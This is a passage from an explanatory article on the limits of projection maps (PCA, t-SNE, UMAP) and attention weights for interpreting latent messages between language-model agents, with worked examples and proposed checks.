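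The two axes of the HyLaT map account for 70.5% of the variance, which Mou and colleagues take as a sign that the latent space has a small number of dominant semantic directions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the averages of five groups lie in a space of at most four dimensions, however long the vectors are. If the groups are tight and far apart, most of the variance is between them, and a few axes will capture most of it. The figure therefore depends on which datasets they chose, and messages from a single dataset might spread over many more directions. There may also be fewer independent cases than points, since with three agents per question, as in their main experiments, 180 vectors could come from as few as 60 questions.

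The Interlat map uses ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. Plans for the same type of task tend to lie close together. Du and colleagues rightly argue that this is not an artefact of the projection. With PCA, a gap between two groups on the map is also a gap in the full space.

But the wording of the plans could explain the groups. The model uses each of these hidden states to choose the next token, so their average over a plan partly reflects the plan's vocabulary. For example, plans for heating something will use "heat" more often than plans for cleaning something. Averaging the ordinary word embeddings of the same plans and mapping the result would show how much of the grouping comes from vocabulary alone. The map of messages before the adapter also effectively shows only the sender, because the sender writes its plan before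 the receiver does anything.

Du and colleagues then compare how far the adapter moves each type of task, on average, with the spread within that type. The shift is largest for simple pick-and-place tasks and heating tasks, at about 21% of the spread, and is about 1% for tasks that involve looking inside a container. They acknowledge that these shifts are moderate, but argue that their directions depend on the task type and so show a structured reorganisation of meaning. However, almost any fixed transformation would move different groups in different directions. For example, rotating a page moves the points at the top sideways and the points at the side up or down, whatever they represent.

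The small shifts on the map are also surprising because the receiver depends heavily on the adapter. Without it, Interlat's success rate on familiar types of task fell from 70.5% to about 4%. The adapter may act mostly in directions that the map's two axes leave out, or change individual vectors in ways that averaging hides. Either way, the map misses most of what makes the message usable.

Zou and colleagues used their map to compare latent steps with text. The latent vectors fell in nearly the same region as the text-based system's vectors and covered most of it. The researchers conclude that latent steps encode meaning similar to that of the correct text responses, with more diversity.

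Overlap on a map is weak evidence that two sets of vectors have similar meanings. Sets that differ only in a direction the map leaves out will still overlap. Both sets here also come from the same model working on the same medical questions, so they could share a region even if the latent steps for one question were closest to the text for a different one. A more direct test would check whether the latent steps for each question are closer to the text for that question than to the text for the other 299.

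Zou and colleagues also measured diversity without a projection, which is good practice. They averaged the cosine similarity between pairs of vectors, where a lower average means more varied directions. In Qwen3-4B the average was 0.104 for latent steps and 0.126 for text, and in Qwen3-14B it was 0.108 and 0.155. But this measure can't distinguish variety of meaning from noise. Random vectors of 2,560 numbers, the width of Qwen3-4B, have an average cosine of about 0, so they would count as more diverse than either the latent steps or the text.

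The system's behaviour does support another of their maps, which shows hidden states before and after multiplication by the matrix that LatentMAS uses to bring them back to the range of input embeddings. The uncorrected vectors drift away from the embeddings, and the correction brings them back. This is expected because Zou and colleagues derived the matrix to minimise this mismatch. The stronger evidence is that the correction raised accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3% on three benchmarks.

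*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business, too, often use projections both to explore and to confirm hypotheses, in ways that may lead to spurious interpretations. It also found that PCA is much more common than t-SNE or UMAP. Researchers who want finer detail than which dataset a message came from will often turn to t-SNE or UMAP, which, unlike PCA, can show gaps that aren't in the data.

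### How t-SNE makes weak groups look strong

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that a t-SNE map can't tell us how well separated its groups are in the original data. Their argument rests on a simple property of the method. If we add the same constant C to every squared distance, each exponential in the neighbour formula becomes

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

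The extra factor is the same for all the neighbours of a message, so it cancels when the program divides by the sum. The probabilities and the map therefore don't change.

In the earlier example, messages B, C and D were at squared distances of 1, 4 and 16 from message A. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives distances of 10.05, 10.20 and 10.77. D was four times as far from A as B was, but is now only 7% further. Yet t-SNE gives B, C and D the same probabilities as before.

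To measure separation, Bergam and colleagues use the silhouette score. For each point, let a be the average distance to the other members of its own group, and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and its average over all points lies between −1 and 1, with values near 0 for groups that are barely separate. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset with groups, there is an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette score is smaller by any factor one likes, but which has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. They built such an impostor for a well-known set of 2,638 blood cells, and its map was almost indistinguishable from the map of the real data.

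They also show that nearly identical data can give very different maps. They started with 200 points that were all equally far apart, so there were no groups to find, and changed the squared distances by at most about 1%. Different changes produced strikingly different t-SNE maps. The changes were chosen to distort the map, which is a harsher test than ordinary noise. But distances between high-dimensional vectors are often nearly equal, so small differences can have a large effect on the map.

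Running PCA before t-SNE breaks the exact cancellation, but Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar maps and very different silhouette scores. UMAP has a milder version of the same weakness. In the example with A, B, C and D, adding 100 to the squared distances only changes UMAP's weight for C from 0.48 to about 0.54 and its weight for D from 0.11 to about 0.05. In Bergam and colleagues' experiments, UMAP's map of the impostor cells looked qualitatively like its map of the real ones. UMAP was also very unstable on their 200 nearly equidistant points.

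However, Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring a constant added to every squared distance also helps t-SNE to ignore noise, because independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to each squared distance. Suppose that messages have 2,000 entries with a standard deviation of 1, and that urgent and routine messages differ by 10 on average in one of them. Two messages of the same kind are typically √4,000 ≈ 63.2 apart, and two of different kinds √4,100 ≈ 64.0, so the silhouette score is only about 0.01. Yet a classifier that uses the right entry would make fewer than one mistake per million messages. If t-SNE draws urgent and routine messages as two islands, it exaggerates the distance between them but correctly suggests that the messages encode urgency.

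A group on the map can be real despite a low silhouette score, and a wide gap between groups isn't necessarily important. How far apart two groups are and how easily a classifier can separate them are different properties, and a t-SNE map can't establish either.

### Size, gaps and perplexity

Because σ adapts to each message's surroundings, the size of a group on a t-SNE map reveals very little about how varied its messages are. If a group's messages were all ten times further apart, and still far from everything else, σ would also be ten times larger and the probabilities would stay the same. The hospital might therefore see two groups of equal size, one of nearly identical form letters and one of very different free-text complaints.

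Gaps between groups have a similar problem. With 2σ² = 4, a message at a distance of 10 gets an exponential of about 10⁻¹¹ and one at a distance of 20 gets about 10⁻⁴⁴. Both are effectively zero, so the difference between them has almost no effect on where the messages are placed. Once two groups share no neighbours, the gap between them depends mostly on the general repulsion between points and, as Kobak and Linderman's experiments suggest, on where the points started.

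The perplexity setting in t-SNE can create false groups on a map or break up real ones. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson drew 500 random points from a single Gaussian in 100 dimensions, so the data had no real clusters. At a perplexity of 2, the map still seemed to show dramatic clusters, because with so few neighbours per point, chance differences in distance appear as structure.

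High perplexity can hide a small group. Suppose that 20 of the hospital's 1,000 messages concern suspected strokes and lie close together. A perplexity of 50 requires more neighbours for each message than the group contains. The entropy formula implies that each stroke message must assign at least 14% of its probability to messages outside the group, even if the group is very distinct. These links pull the group towards the rest of the map. At a perplexity of 10, the group could appear separate, but other groups might break up. Someone who tries several values and keeps the clearest map is likely to end up with one that shows the pattern they were looking for.

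### Rare messages and average messages

Some of the most interesting messages for an inspector are rare, such as those from a malfunctioning agent or about an unusual kind of patient. t-SNE is poorly suited to finding them. It gives every point a minimum total probability of being another point's neighbour, so it pulls even an extreme outlier towards some of the others.

Bergam and colleagues prove a limit on how isolated a point can look in a t-SNE map. They measure isolation as the width of the empty gap between an outlier and all other points, divided by the diameter of the rest of the data (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). In a finished map with many points, this ratio can't be much above 3.3, whatever its value in the original data. In their experiments it was seldom above 0.2.

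Another test used a random subset of real financial data with 5,050 users, 50 of whom were committing fraud. The fraudulent users mostly stood apart on a PCA map but were mixed in with everyone else on the t-SNE map. A hospital looking for a few corrupted messages among thousands should therefore start with PCA or, better, with distances in the full vector space, because PCA can also miss corrupted messages if they differ from the rest in a low-variance direction.

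A point near the centre of the data can cause the opposite problem. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE drew as two clear clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared from the map. In 2,000 dimensions, if each entry has a standard deviation of 1, two points from the same group are typically about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the group's centre. If the two groups aren't too far apart, a single point in the middle therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and t-SNE assigns less probability to the links within each group. Low perplexity makes this worse because each point's probability is spread over fewer neighbours.

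This could easily happen by accident. A researcher might add the average message to a map as a reference point, or the triage agent might send nearly the same bland message for every empty form. UMAP was less sensitive than t-SNE to a single added point, but several added points could still change the shape of its clusters significantly.

Bergam and colleagues ran an experiment on text, which is closer to the case of messages between agents. They used vectors of 1,024 numbers that a language model had computed for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 specially constructed central points could halve the silhouette score of the articles on the t-SNE map. Adding 1,100 distant outliers left the five clusters intact, because t-SNE placed the outliers among them. A t-SNE map can therefore obscure real groups when relatively few central points are added, and it can hide a large number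 of outliers.

### The dispute over single-cell maps

Biologists have argued about these problems for longer than language model researchers have, because they routinely use maps of single cells. Each point is a cell, and its vector lists how active thousands of genes are. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that t-SNE and UMAP are unreliable for exploring such data. According to Bergam and colleagues, Chari and Pachter's experiments found that the maps were highly distorted and often misrepresented both neighbourhoods and clusters.

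In a reply, Lause, Berens and Kobak accept that the maps don't preserve distances, but argue that Chari and Pachter used inadequate measures of quality. Using measures of whether cells keep their neighbours and cell types stay together, they found that t-SNE and UMAP maps do provide relevant biological information.

The defenders have some theoretical support. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters, by analysing the early phase in which the program strengthens the attraction between neighbours. Later work extended this result to more kinds of data. But it doesn't follow from the proof that groups on a map were well separated in the data. Real datasets also may not meet the proof's conditions. Bergam and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues (2021) on real datasets with known clusters that t-SNE failed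 to show even after reasonable tuning.

Much of the disagreement is about what a map is for. Critics are right that one shouldn't read distances, sizes or degrees of separation from it, but it can still usefully suggest which items belong together, as defenders argue. A map of messages is therefore a reasonable way to find something to test, such as an unexpected group, but a poor way to decide whether a message encodes urgency.

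The difference matters when maps reach readers who don't know the method. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) discusses a US project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers, which drew criticism for a UMAP map coloured by self-reported race. The groups looked well defined, but this was an artefact of UMAP, and the map carried no warning about it. A map of agents' messages in a safety report could mislead in the same way, for instance by suggesting that honest and deceptive messages are two distinct kinds.

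### Checks that help

The easiest check is to redraw the map with different random seeds, starting positions and values of perplexity or n_neighbors. A group that appears in only a few runs deserves little trust, but one that appears in every run may still be spurious. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* describes datasets whose clusters and outliers change from run to run, and others whose maps are extremely stable while overfitting noise. Noise can be stable because every run uses the same messages and therefore nearly the same lists of neighbours, including those that arose by chance. Mapping different random halves of the messages also helps, and mapping newly collected messages is better.

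A comparison with artificial data shows what the map looks like when there are no groups. One way to make such data is to shuffle each entry separately across messages, so that the first number of one message may end up with the second number of another. This keeps each entry's range but destroys the relations between entries. If the shuffled data also produce islands, the islands in the original map mean little. A lack of islands in the shuffled data is less informative, because shuffling also destroys smooth variation and correlations that don't form groups. A stricter comparison uses random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real messages. Du and colleagues fed such vectors to Interlat's receiver, and the same approach would work for maps.

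Neighbour-preservation scores measure how far the map can be trusted locally. For each message i, let Nᵢ be its k nearest neighbours in the full space and Mᵢ its k nearest neighbours on the page. With n messages, the score is

(1 / nk) × Σᵢ |Nᵢ ∩ Mᵢ|

which is the average share of neighbours that the map keeps. For 1,000 messages and k = 15, a random arrangement would score about 0.015. It is best to compute the score separately for each group of interest, since a good average can hide a badly drawn minority. Even a perfect score doesn't mean that groups are well separated, though. The impostor dataset has exactly the same order of neighbours as the real one, so the map would get the same score for both.

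The most useful check is to return to the original vectors and compare distances within and between the supposed groups, compute the silhouette score, or train a classifier and test it on new messages. The new messages matter because the groups came from the map, and testing the same points again can't show that a division is arbitrary. If someone cuts a single round cloud of points down the middle, for example, the two halves will still differ significantly on average.

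Reading the inputs behind a few messages from each group takes little effort and is often more informative than another projection. A researcher can then colour the map by other properties that might explain a group, such as prompt length, template, language or date.

### An island of urgent patients

Suppose two other hospitals use the same triage agent, and the 1,000 saved messages come from all three. Of these, 200 are urgent. A t-SNE map shows a small, separate cluster of 130 messages, 120 of them urgent. Someone proposes to put the map in a report as evidence that the agent's messages encode urgency.

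The island is a real cluster in the message vectors. It appears with every seed, at perplexities from 10 to 50, and in random halves of the data, but not in the shuffled version. On the map, its messages keep most of their neighbours from the full space, where they are also closer to each other than to other messages.

The staff then test whether the colour pattern could be due to chance. For each urgent message, they find the ten nearest neighbours in the full space. On average, 59% of these neighbours are urgent. When the staff shuffle the urgency labels across all 1,000 messages, the average drops to about 20%, the overall share of urgent messages. This looks like strong support for the claim.

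Someone then reads the inputs and finds that all 130 messages in the island come from one partner hospital, where staff enter complaints on a form with fixed headings. They mostly use the form for emergency arrivals, because routine patients there book by phone. The triage agent's hidden states reflect the headings, which happen to correlate with urgency.

Shuffling the labels within each hospital leaves the average at 59%, because nearly all messages from the partner hospital are still labelled urgent. Of the other 870 messages, 80 are urgent, and about 9% of the neighbours of those 80 are urgent too, as one would expect if urgency had no effect on which messages lie close together.

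To confirm this, the staff can copy routine complaints onto the partner hospital's form and rewrite that hospital's urgent complaints as free text. They then run the triage agent on both sets and look up the nearest neighbours of the new messages in the full vector space. If the messages about routine complaints fall in the island and those about urgent complaints fall outside it, the form is what causes the island.

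Even then, the messages might encode urgency in a direction that contributes almost nothing to distances, like the single entry out of 2,000 in the earlier example. A classifier could still find that direction, but the staff would have to train and test the classifier on urgent and routine cases from both the form and free text. Otherwise, it might just learn to recognise the form.

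## Attention weights as a record of what the receiver reads

Attention weights, unlike maps, come from the receiver. It computes them anyway, so collecting them takes little extra work and doesn't require altering the message. But a large weight doesn't show that the receiver uses what the message contains.

### Adding up the weights

Written out in full, the weight that position t gives to position j in one attention head is

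a(t→j) = exp(q_t·kⱼ/√d + m_tj) / Σᵢ exp(q_t·kᵢ/√d + m_ti)

Here q and k are queries and keys, as before, and the extra term m is the mask. The mask is 0 for positions that t may use and −∞ for all others, which makes the weights of those others exactly 0. Language models use the mask to hide later positions from earlier ones.

If a message occupies a set of positions M, its share of the head's attention is

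share(t) = Σ a(t→j), summed over the positions j in M

A message with three positions and attention weights of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.10 has a 0.35 share of the attention. To calculate this share, a researcher records where the message starts and ends in the receiver's input, runs the receiver with a setting that returns attention weights, and adds up the weights on the message's positions. Many fast attention programs never store these weights, so the researcher may need a slower version. For a generated word such as "Tuesday", the researcher uses the weights at the position just before it, because the model predicts each token from the previous position.

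This gives one share for each head, layer and generated token. A receiver with 30 layers of 16 heads that writes 50 tokens produces 24,000 shares for a single message, so most researchers report averages. Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025), in *KVComm*, average over all heads in a layer and all tokens of the receiver's question:

S = (1 / H|Q|) Σ a(t→j), summed over heads, question tokens t and message positions j

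where H is the number of heads and |Q| the number of question tokens. They use the score to decide which layers of the sender's cache to transmit.

When there are several senders, the researcher adds up the attention weights for each sender's positions separately. In a LatentMAS chain, for example, the solver's cache contains the planner's positions, then the critic's, then the refiner's, and each part contains prompt positions and latent steps.

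Long messages tend to get larger shares of attention because they have more positions. Suppose the scheduling agent's input has 50 positions, of which 8 hold a message from the triage agent and 2 hold a message from a medical records agent. A head gives the triage message 0.30 of its attention and the records message 0.12. *MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten et al., 2026) corrects for length with a measure called lift, which is a message's share divided by the fraction of positions it occupies. The triage message has a lift of 0.30/(8/50) ≈ 1.9 and the records message 0.12/(2/50) = 3, so the records message gets more attention per position.

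### Messages without their own positions

Researchers can compute the share of attention that a message receives only if the message has its own positions. Messages have their own positions in LatentMAS and in Du and colleagues' Interlat system, but not in activation merging or Cache-to-Cache.

If a program adds a message to a position that already holds part of the receiver's prompt, the key at that position has two parts, k_prompt and k_message. The weight is then proportional to

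exp(q·(k_prompt + k_message)/√d) = exp(q·k_prompt/√d) × exp(q·k_message/√d)

This is a product, so there is no unique way to divide the weight between the prompt and the message. If each part alone would give exp(1) ≈ 2.7, together they give about 7.4. Activation merging mixes the two parts further, because the layer normalises the combined vector before computing the key. The value vector is easier to split in Cache-to-Cache. Given the joint weight a, the head's output contains a × v_prompt and a × v_message, and a researcher can compare their lengths.

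Attention weights can also miss a message sent by activation merging. Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it received, so a hidden state passes to later layers at its own position without any attention. Ramesh and Li replace the hidden state at the receiver's last position with the sender's, and the receiver predicts the first word of its answer from that position. The message could therefore determine this word even if no attention head gave the position any weight.

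Liu lists learned cross-attention as another way to bring in a message. If the receiver has a separate attention step that covers only the message, the weights over the message always add up to 1, even if the receiver later ignores the result. The weights can therefore show only how attention divides between parts of the message, or between several senders.

### Attention between agents in TarMAC

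Researchers used this kind of attention between agents before it was common for the agents to be language models. In *TarMAC*, Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018) trained small recurrent networks to cooperate in simulated environments. At each step, every agent broadcasts a signature of 16 numbers, which works as a key, and a value of 32 numbers, which holds the content. Each receiving agent computes a query from its own state and compares it with all the signatures to get the attention weights. The average of the values under those weights is part of its input for the next step. The agents learn to do this from the task reward, without being told which agents to attend to.

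Agents seem to give the most weight to messages that are useful to them. In one task, four agents must find squares of assigned colours on a grid, and each sees only a small area around itself. In an example run, agents 1 and 2 need red and attend to agent 4 just after it has crossed red. Later, agent 4 needs blue and attends to agent 2 when agent 2 reaches blue. Once all four have reached their goals, they mostly attend to their own messages. In a traffic simulation, cars get the most attention when they are between junctions, where their observations matter most to others. The number of cars that get a weight above 0.1 rises with the number on the road, but only loosely (rank correlation 0.49).

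Das and colleagues also trained a version that averages all messages equally, to test whether the attention weights affect performance. When all four agents were looking for red on the larger grid, both versions succeeded 89.5% of the time, against 83.6% without communication. Messages clearly helped, but choosing whom to attend to made no measurable difference. When the agents had different goals, attention reached 85.8% and averaging 82.4%, a gap about as large as the uncertainty in the results. In a 3D house, attention reached 68.9% and averaging 64.3%, and the agents with attention also needed fewer steps. An attention pattern can be easy to interpret even in a task where it barely affects the outcome.

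Das and colleagues mention "leakage" as a drawback in competitive settings. Without a mask, attention weights can be tiny but never exactly zero, so some of each agent's message always reaches its opponents. The same applies when a language model attends to a vector message, so a small share of attention doesn't prove that nothing got through.

### HyLaT's attention across two rounds

Mou and colleagues, who mapped HyLaT's messages with PCA, also examined what the agents attend to. They followed one two-round debate about how others would feel about Jordan, who hugs people whether he knows them or not. The options are "like kissing him", "uncomfortable" and "happy". For each round, they list the tokens an agent attends to most when it generates its first latent vector and when it writes its answer.

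In the first round, the first latent vector attends mainly to words from the question and instructions, such as "context", "answer" and "uncomfortable". The written answer attends more to the agent's own latent vectors. In the second round, the first latent vector attends mainly to the other agent's latent vectors from the previous round. The final answer attends to both the other agent's text and the agent's own latent vectors.

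Mou and colleagues call the second-round pattern suggestive evidence that information passes between agents through the latent vectors, but warn that attention patterns are not causal explanations. The pattern probably isn't just a preference for recent text, because their debate prompt repeats the question after the other agents' responses. However, it is a single example. They rank the items but don't give the attention weights, so we can't tell whether the other agent's vectors got 40% of the attention or 4%. They also don't say which layers and heads the ranking combines.

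A useful test would replace the other agent's latent vectors with ones from a different question and check what the agent attends to. If the replacements still dominate the list, the attention reflects the vectors' type or their place in the prompt, not information about Jordan.

### Attention to latent vectors in single models

Several recent studies measure attention to latent vectors in a single model that feeds its own hidden states back as inputs before answering. These vectors enter the model in much the same way as messages from another agent would.

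Suleymanzade and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to solve maths word problems with six latent vectors. As the model began its answer, the latent vectors had an average lift of 0.633 in the last layer, compared with 0.542 for CODI, a competing method. At the final position before the answer, the lift was 0.544 for their model and 0.295 for CODI. They conclude that their model uses its latent reasoning more effectively than CODI does.

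The comparison may be right, but a lift below 1 means that the latent vectors got a smaller share of the attention than their share of the positions. With questions of about 55 tokens, a lift of 0.633 corresponds to roughly 6% of the attention. The analysis also covers only the last layer, and the model may read its latent vectors in earlier layers.

In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), models solve a graph problem with a chain of latent vectors. When the model predicts its answer, about half of the first layer's attention goes to the last vector. Here an intervention is consistent with the attention weights. The researchers replaced up to eight earlier vectors with noise and let the model recompute the later ones, but restored the original last vector before the answer. One version of the model kept 99% accuracy. Low attention at the moment of answering doesn't make the earlier vectors dispensable,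 because the model needs them to build the last one.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines a very small transformer with three layers of two heads each. Several heads gave strong weight from the answer position directly to one of the inputs, x₃, which is consistent with the model copying x₃ into its answer instead of getting it from the latent vectors. A researcher can look at every attention map in a model with six heads, but this isn't practical for a model with hundreds.

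The strongest warning comes from models that answer questions about images. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention three such models gave to their latent vectors, averaged over all heads and layers, then replaced the vectors with zeros and measured again. The attention shares below are for the tokens right after the latent vectors, and the accuracies are for 3,000 questions.

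| Model | Share, own vectors | Share, zeros | Accuracy, own vectors | Accuracy, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanteRn (supervised version) | 0.46% | 2.23% | 78% | 79% |
| LVR | 4.02% | 5.20% | 73% | 76% |
| Monet (reinforcement learning version) | 1.92% | 7.08% | 83% | 85% |

All three models gave more attention to zeros than to their own vectors, and none became less accurate. The zeros contain no information about the image, so the extra attention can't be a sign of useful content.

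The attention formula may explain this. In the first layer, a zero vector has a key of zero, apart from any fixed offset that the layer adds, so its score is 0 and exp(0) = 1. If most other positions have negative scores, such as −2, they get only exp(−2) ≈ 0.14 each, and the zero vector gets about seven times as much attention as each of them. In LanteRn and Monet, zeros drew their largest share of attention in the first quarter of the layers, which fits this explanation. In LVR, the peak came later.

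### Attention sinks

The attention weights in a head must add up to 1, even when no position holds anything relevant. In many trained language models, much of the weight then goes to the first few positions, which every later position can attend to. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named these positions attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*.

They noticed the effect when running models on very long texts with a cache that held only the most recent 1,024 tokens. Llama-2-13B broke down as soon as the first tokens of the text dropped out of the cache. Its perplexity, here a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, which suggests that the model needed tokens in these positions but that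 it hardly mattered which ones.

This is a serious problem for the hospital, because the triage agent's message occupies the first position in the scheduling agent's input. If the scheduler's heads give that position 60% of their attention on average, they might give a line break there just as much. Whether a vector message in first position becomes a sink probably depends on the model, since some models seem to rely on a particular start marker. In LatentMAS, the first position in the solver's cache belongs to the planner's prompt, so dividing the attention by agent would credit the planner with any that goes to the sink. In HyLaT's example, the start-of-text marker tops all four lists of attended tokens.

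Sinks also distort lift. If the first position takes half of the attention and the rest is spread evenly, a message elsewhere in a long input has a lift of about 0.5. Suleymanzade and colleagues' figure of 0.633 could therefore mean that the latent vectors got slightly more than an even share of the attention that didn't go to a sink. We would need to know the weight on the first position to tell.

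A researcher can put a few ordinary tokens in front of the message, or leave out the first positions and rescale the remaining weights. If the message has a share of 0.06 and the sink at the first positions takes 0.5, the rescaled share is 0.12. Measuring the share of a mismatched message in the same place is also useful. If that share is just as large, the attention may have little to do with the message's content.

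### The length of the value vectors

A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a position's contribution also depends on how long that vector is. Suppose a message has three positions:

| Position | Weight | Length of value vector | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

Position 1 gets the most attention but contributes the least, and the reverse is true of position 2, so a chart of attention weights would put them in the wrong order of contribution.

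Differences like this are common in practice. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of each weighted vector in BERT, an older language model. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives a lot of attention to separator tokens and punctuation. They found that the value vectors at those positions were short, so they contributed little. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that sinks in newer models also tend to have small values, so a head can put weight there without much effect on its output.

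The zeros that Viveiros and colleagues inserted are an extreme case because their value vectors in the first layer are also zero (again apart from a fixed offset). A head in that layer could put all its attention weight on them and get nothing from them. In later layers, the same positions can pick up content from elsewhere.

Weighted lengths are a better measure than weights alone, but they ignore direction. If the vectors at positions 2 and 3 point in opposite directions, their contributions of 0.4 and 0.3 mostly cancel, leaving 0.1. For a whole message, it is better to add the weighted vectors and then take the length of the sum. Each head's output also passes through another matrix before it joins the hidden state, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. Kobayashi and colleagues include that matrix in their calculation.

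A position with a value of zero still has some effect, because the weight it takes is no longer available to other positions. If an empty message gets a weight of 0.6, the other positions' contributions to that head's output shrink to 40% of what they would be without the message. An empty message might therefore change the receiver's answer.

### Mixed positions and averaged heads

From the second layer upwards, each position also holds information from other positions, so the scheduler's answer may depend on the triage message even if the answer tokens never attend to it. For example, the word "appointment" in the scheduler's prompt could attend to the message at layer 5, and the answer tokens could attend to "appointment" at layer 20. Someone who measured attention only from the answer tokens would find that the message's share was near zero.

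Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, suggest a correction called attention rollout. They average the heads in each layer into one table of weights A, and replace it with

Ã = ½A + ½I

where I is the identity matrix. The second term represents the part of each hidden state that passes through the layer unchanged. Multiplying these tables across layers gives an estimate of how much each input position reaches the output, including indirect routes. Suppose "appointment" gives the message a weight of 0.4 in one layer, the answer position gives "appointment" 0.5 in the next, and nothing else attends to the message. The direct share from the answer position is 0, but rollout gives 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Rollout still ignores value vectors, and the equal split between the two terms is an assumption.

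Mixing also makes it hard to attribute attention to a sender. In LatentMAS, the critic's latent steps attend to the planner's cache, so attention to the critic's positions may pick up content that came from the planner.

Averaging over heads also hides differences between them. If one head out of 16 gives the message a share of 0.9 and the other 15 give it 0.02 each, the average is 0.075, the same as if all 16 gave it 0.075. In the first case, though, one head may be dedicated to reading the message. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found that fewer than 5% of heads in the models they studied copy relevant facts out of a long text. Switching these heads off made the models invent answers, whereas switching off the same number of other heads did much less damage. The small average shares in Viveiros and colleagues' table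 could therefore hide a few heads with large shares, although the accuracies suggest that such heads wouldn't matter much there.

Reporting the most attentive heads alongside the average can mislead, because among 480 heads a few will probably give any message a large share of their attention by chance or because of its position. It is safer to pick the heads on one half of the cases and check on the other half whether they respond differently to matched and mismatched messages.

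### The argument over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. The debate concerned text models, mostly older recurrent networks with one attention layer just before the output. Attention weights should be easier to interpret in those networks than in a transformer, where many more layers separate a weight from the answer.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ran two kinds of test on classification, question answering and inference tasks. They first compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is left out, and found generally weak correlations. They then changed only the attention weights, keeping the rest of the trained network fixed. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights that were as different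 as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same prediction, which they often found. For one negative film review, two very different sets of weights produced effectively the same output. They argued that if several incompatible patterns of attention lead to the same decision, we can't say that the pattern we observed caused it.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the model's decision changed. Removing the most attended item usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in most cases it didn't change the decision. They then removed items in order of estimated importance until the decision changed. Ranking by attention often required removing many items. Ranking by gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each weight, often required removing fewer. They concluded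 that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had found their alternative weights through a separate search for each text, while a real model computes its weights with the same parameters that it uses for everything else. They therefore trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention. This worked to some extent, but was harder than changing the weights one text at a time. They also gave the attention weights from both kinds of model to a simpler network that processes each word separately. The original models' weights helped this network more than those from the models trained to differ, which suggests that the original weights carried information about which words matter.

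In another test, they set all attention weights equal and retrained the model. It did just as well on some of Jain and Wallace's datasets, so learned attention added little there, and those datasets couldn't be used to test whether attention explains the model's predictions. Das and colleagues ran the same test on agents by averaging messages.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept one plausible account among several, whereas Jain and Wallace want the weights to identify what actually drove the output. The stricter standard is the relevant one for inspecting messages, because the hospital wants to know whether a different message would have led to a different booking. A plausible account of the scheduler's attention is not enough to establish that.

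Serrano and Smith's result is probably the most useful here because their test is closest to the hospital's question. Attention weights are reasonable for choosing which senders, positions or layers to test first. But a high share of attention is only weak evidence that the receiver uses what it attends to. A low share is also weak evidence that it doesn't, unless the researcher has checked value lengths, individual heads and indirect routes.

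### Blocking attention

Attention blocking is an experiment in which the researcher sets the attention mask to −∞ for chosen pairs of positions, so that the receiver can't take anything from the message through those pairs, and checks whether the answer changes. The receiver's prompt, parameters and position numbers stay the same.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used this method to trace how a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked the last position from attending to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words, in a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Information from the other words reached the last position in earlier layers than information about the subject did.

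The hospital could do the same with the triage message. If it blocks only the answer tokens from attending to the message and the bookings stay the same, the message may still have an effect through the scheduler's prompt tokens. If it then blocks the prompt tokens too and the bookings change, the scheduler probably takes in the message while processing its prompt. Blocking attention in a few layers at a time then shows roughly which layers are involved. For HyLaT, one could block the second-round latent vectors from attending to the other agent's latent vectors and count how many final answers change. This would test the route that Mou and colleagues' example suggests.

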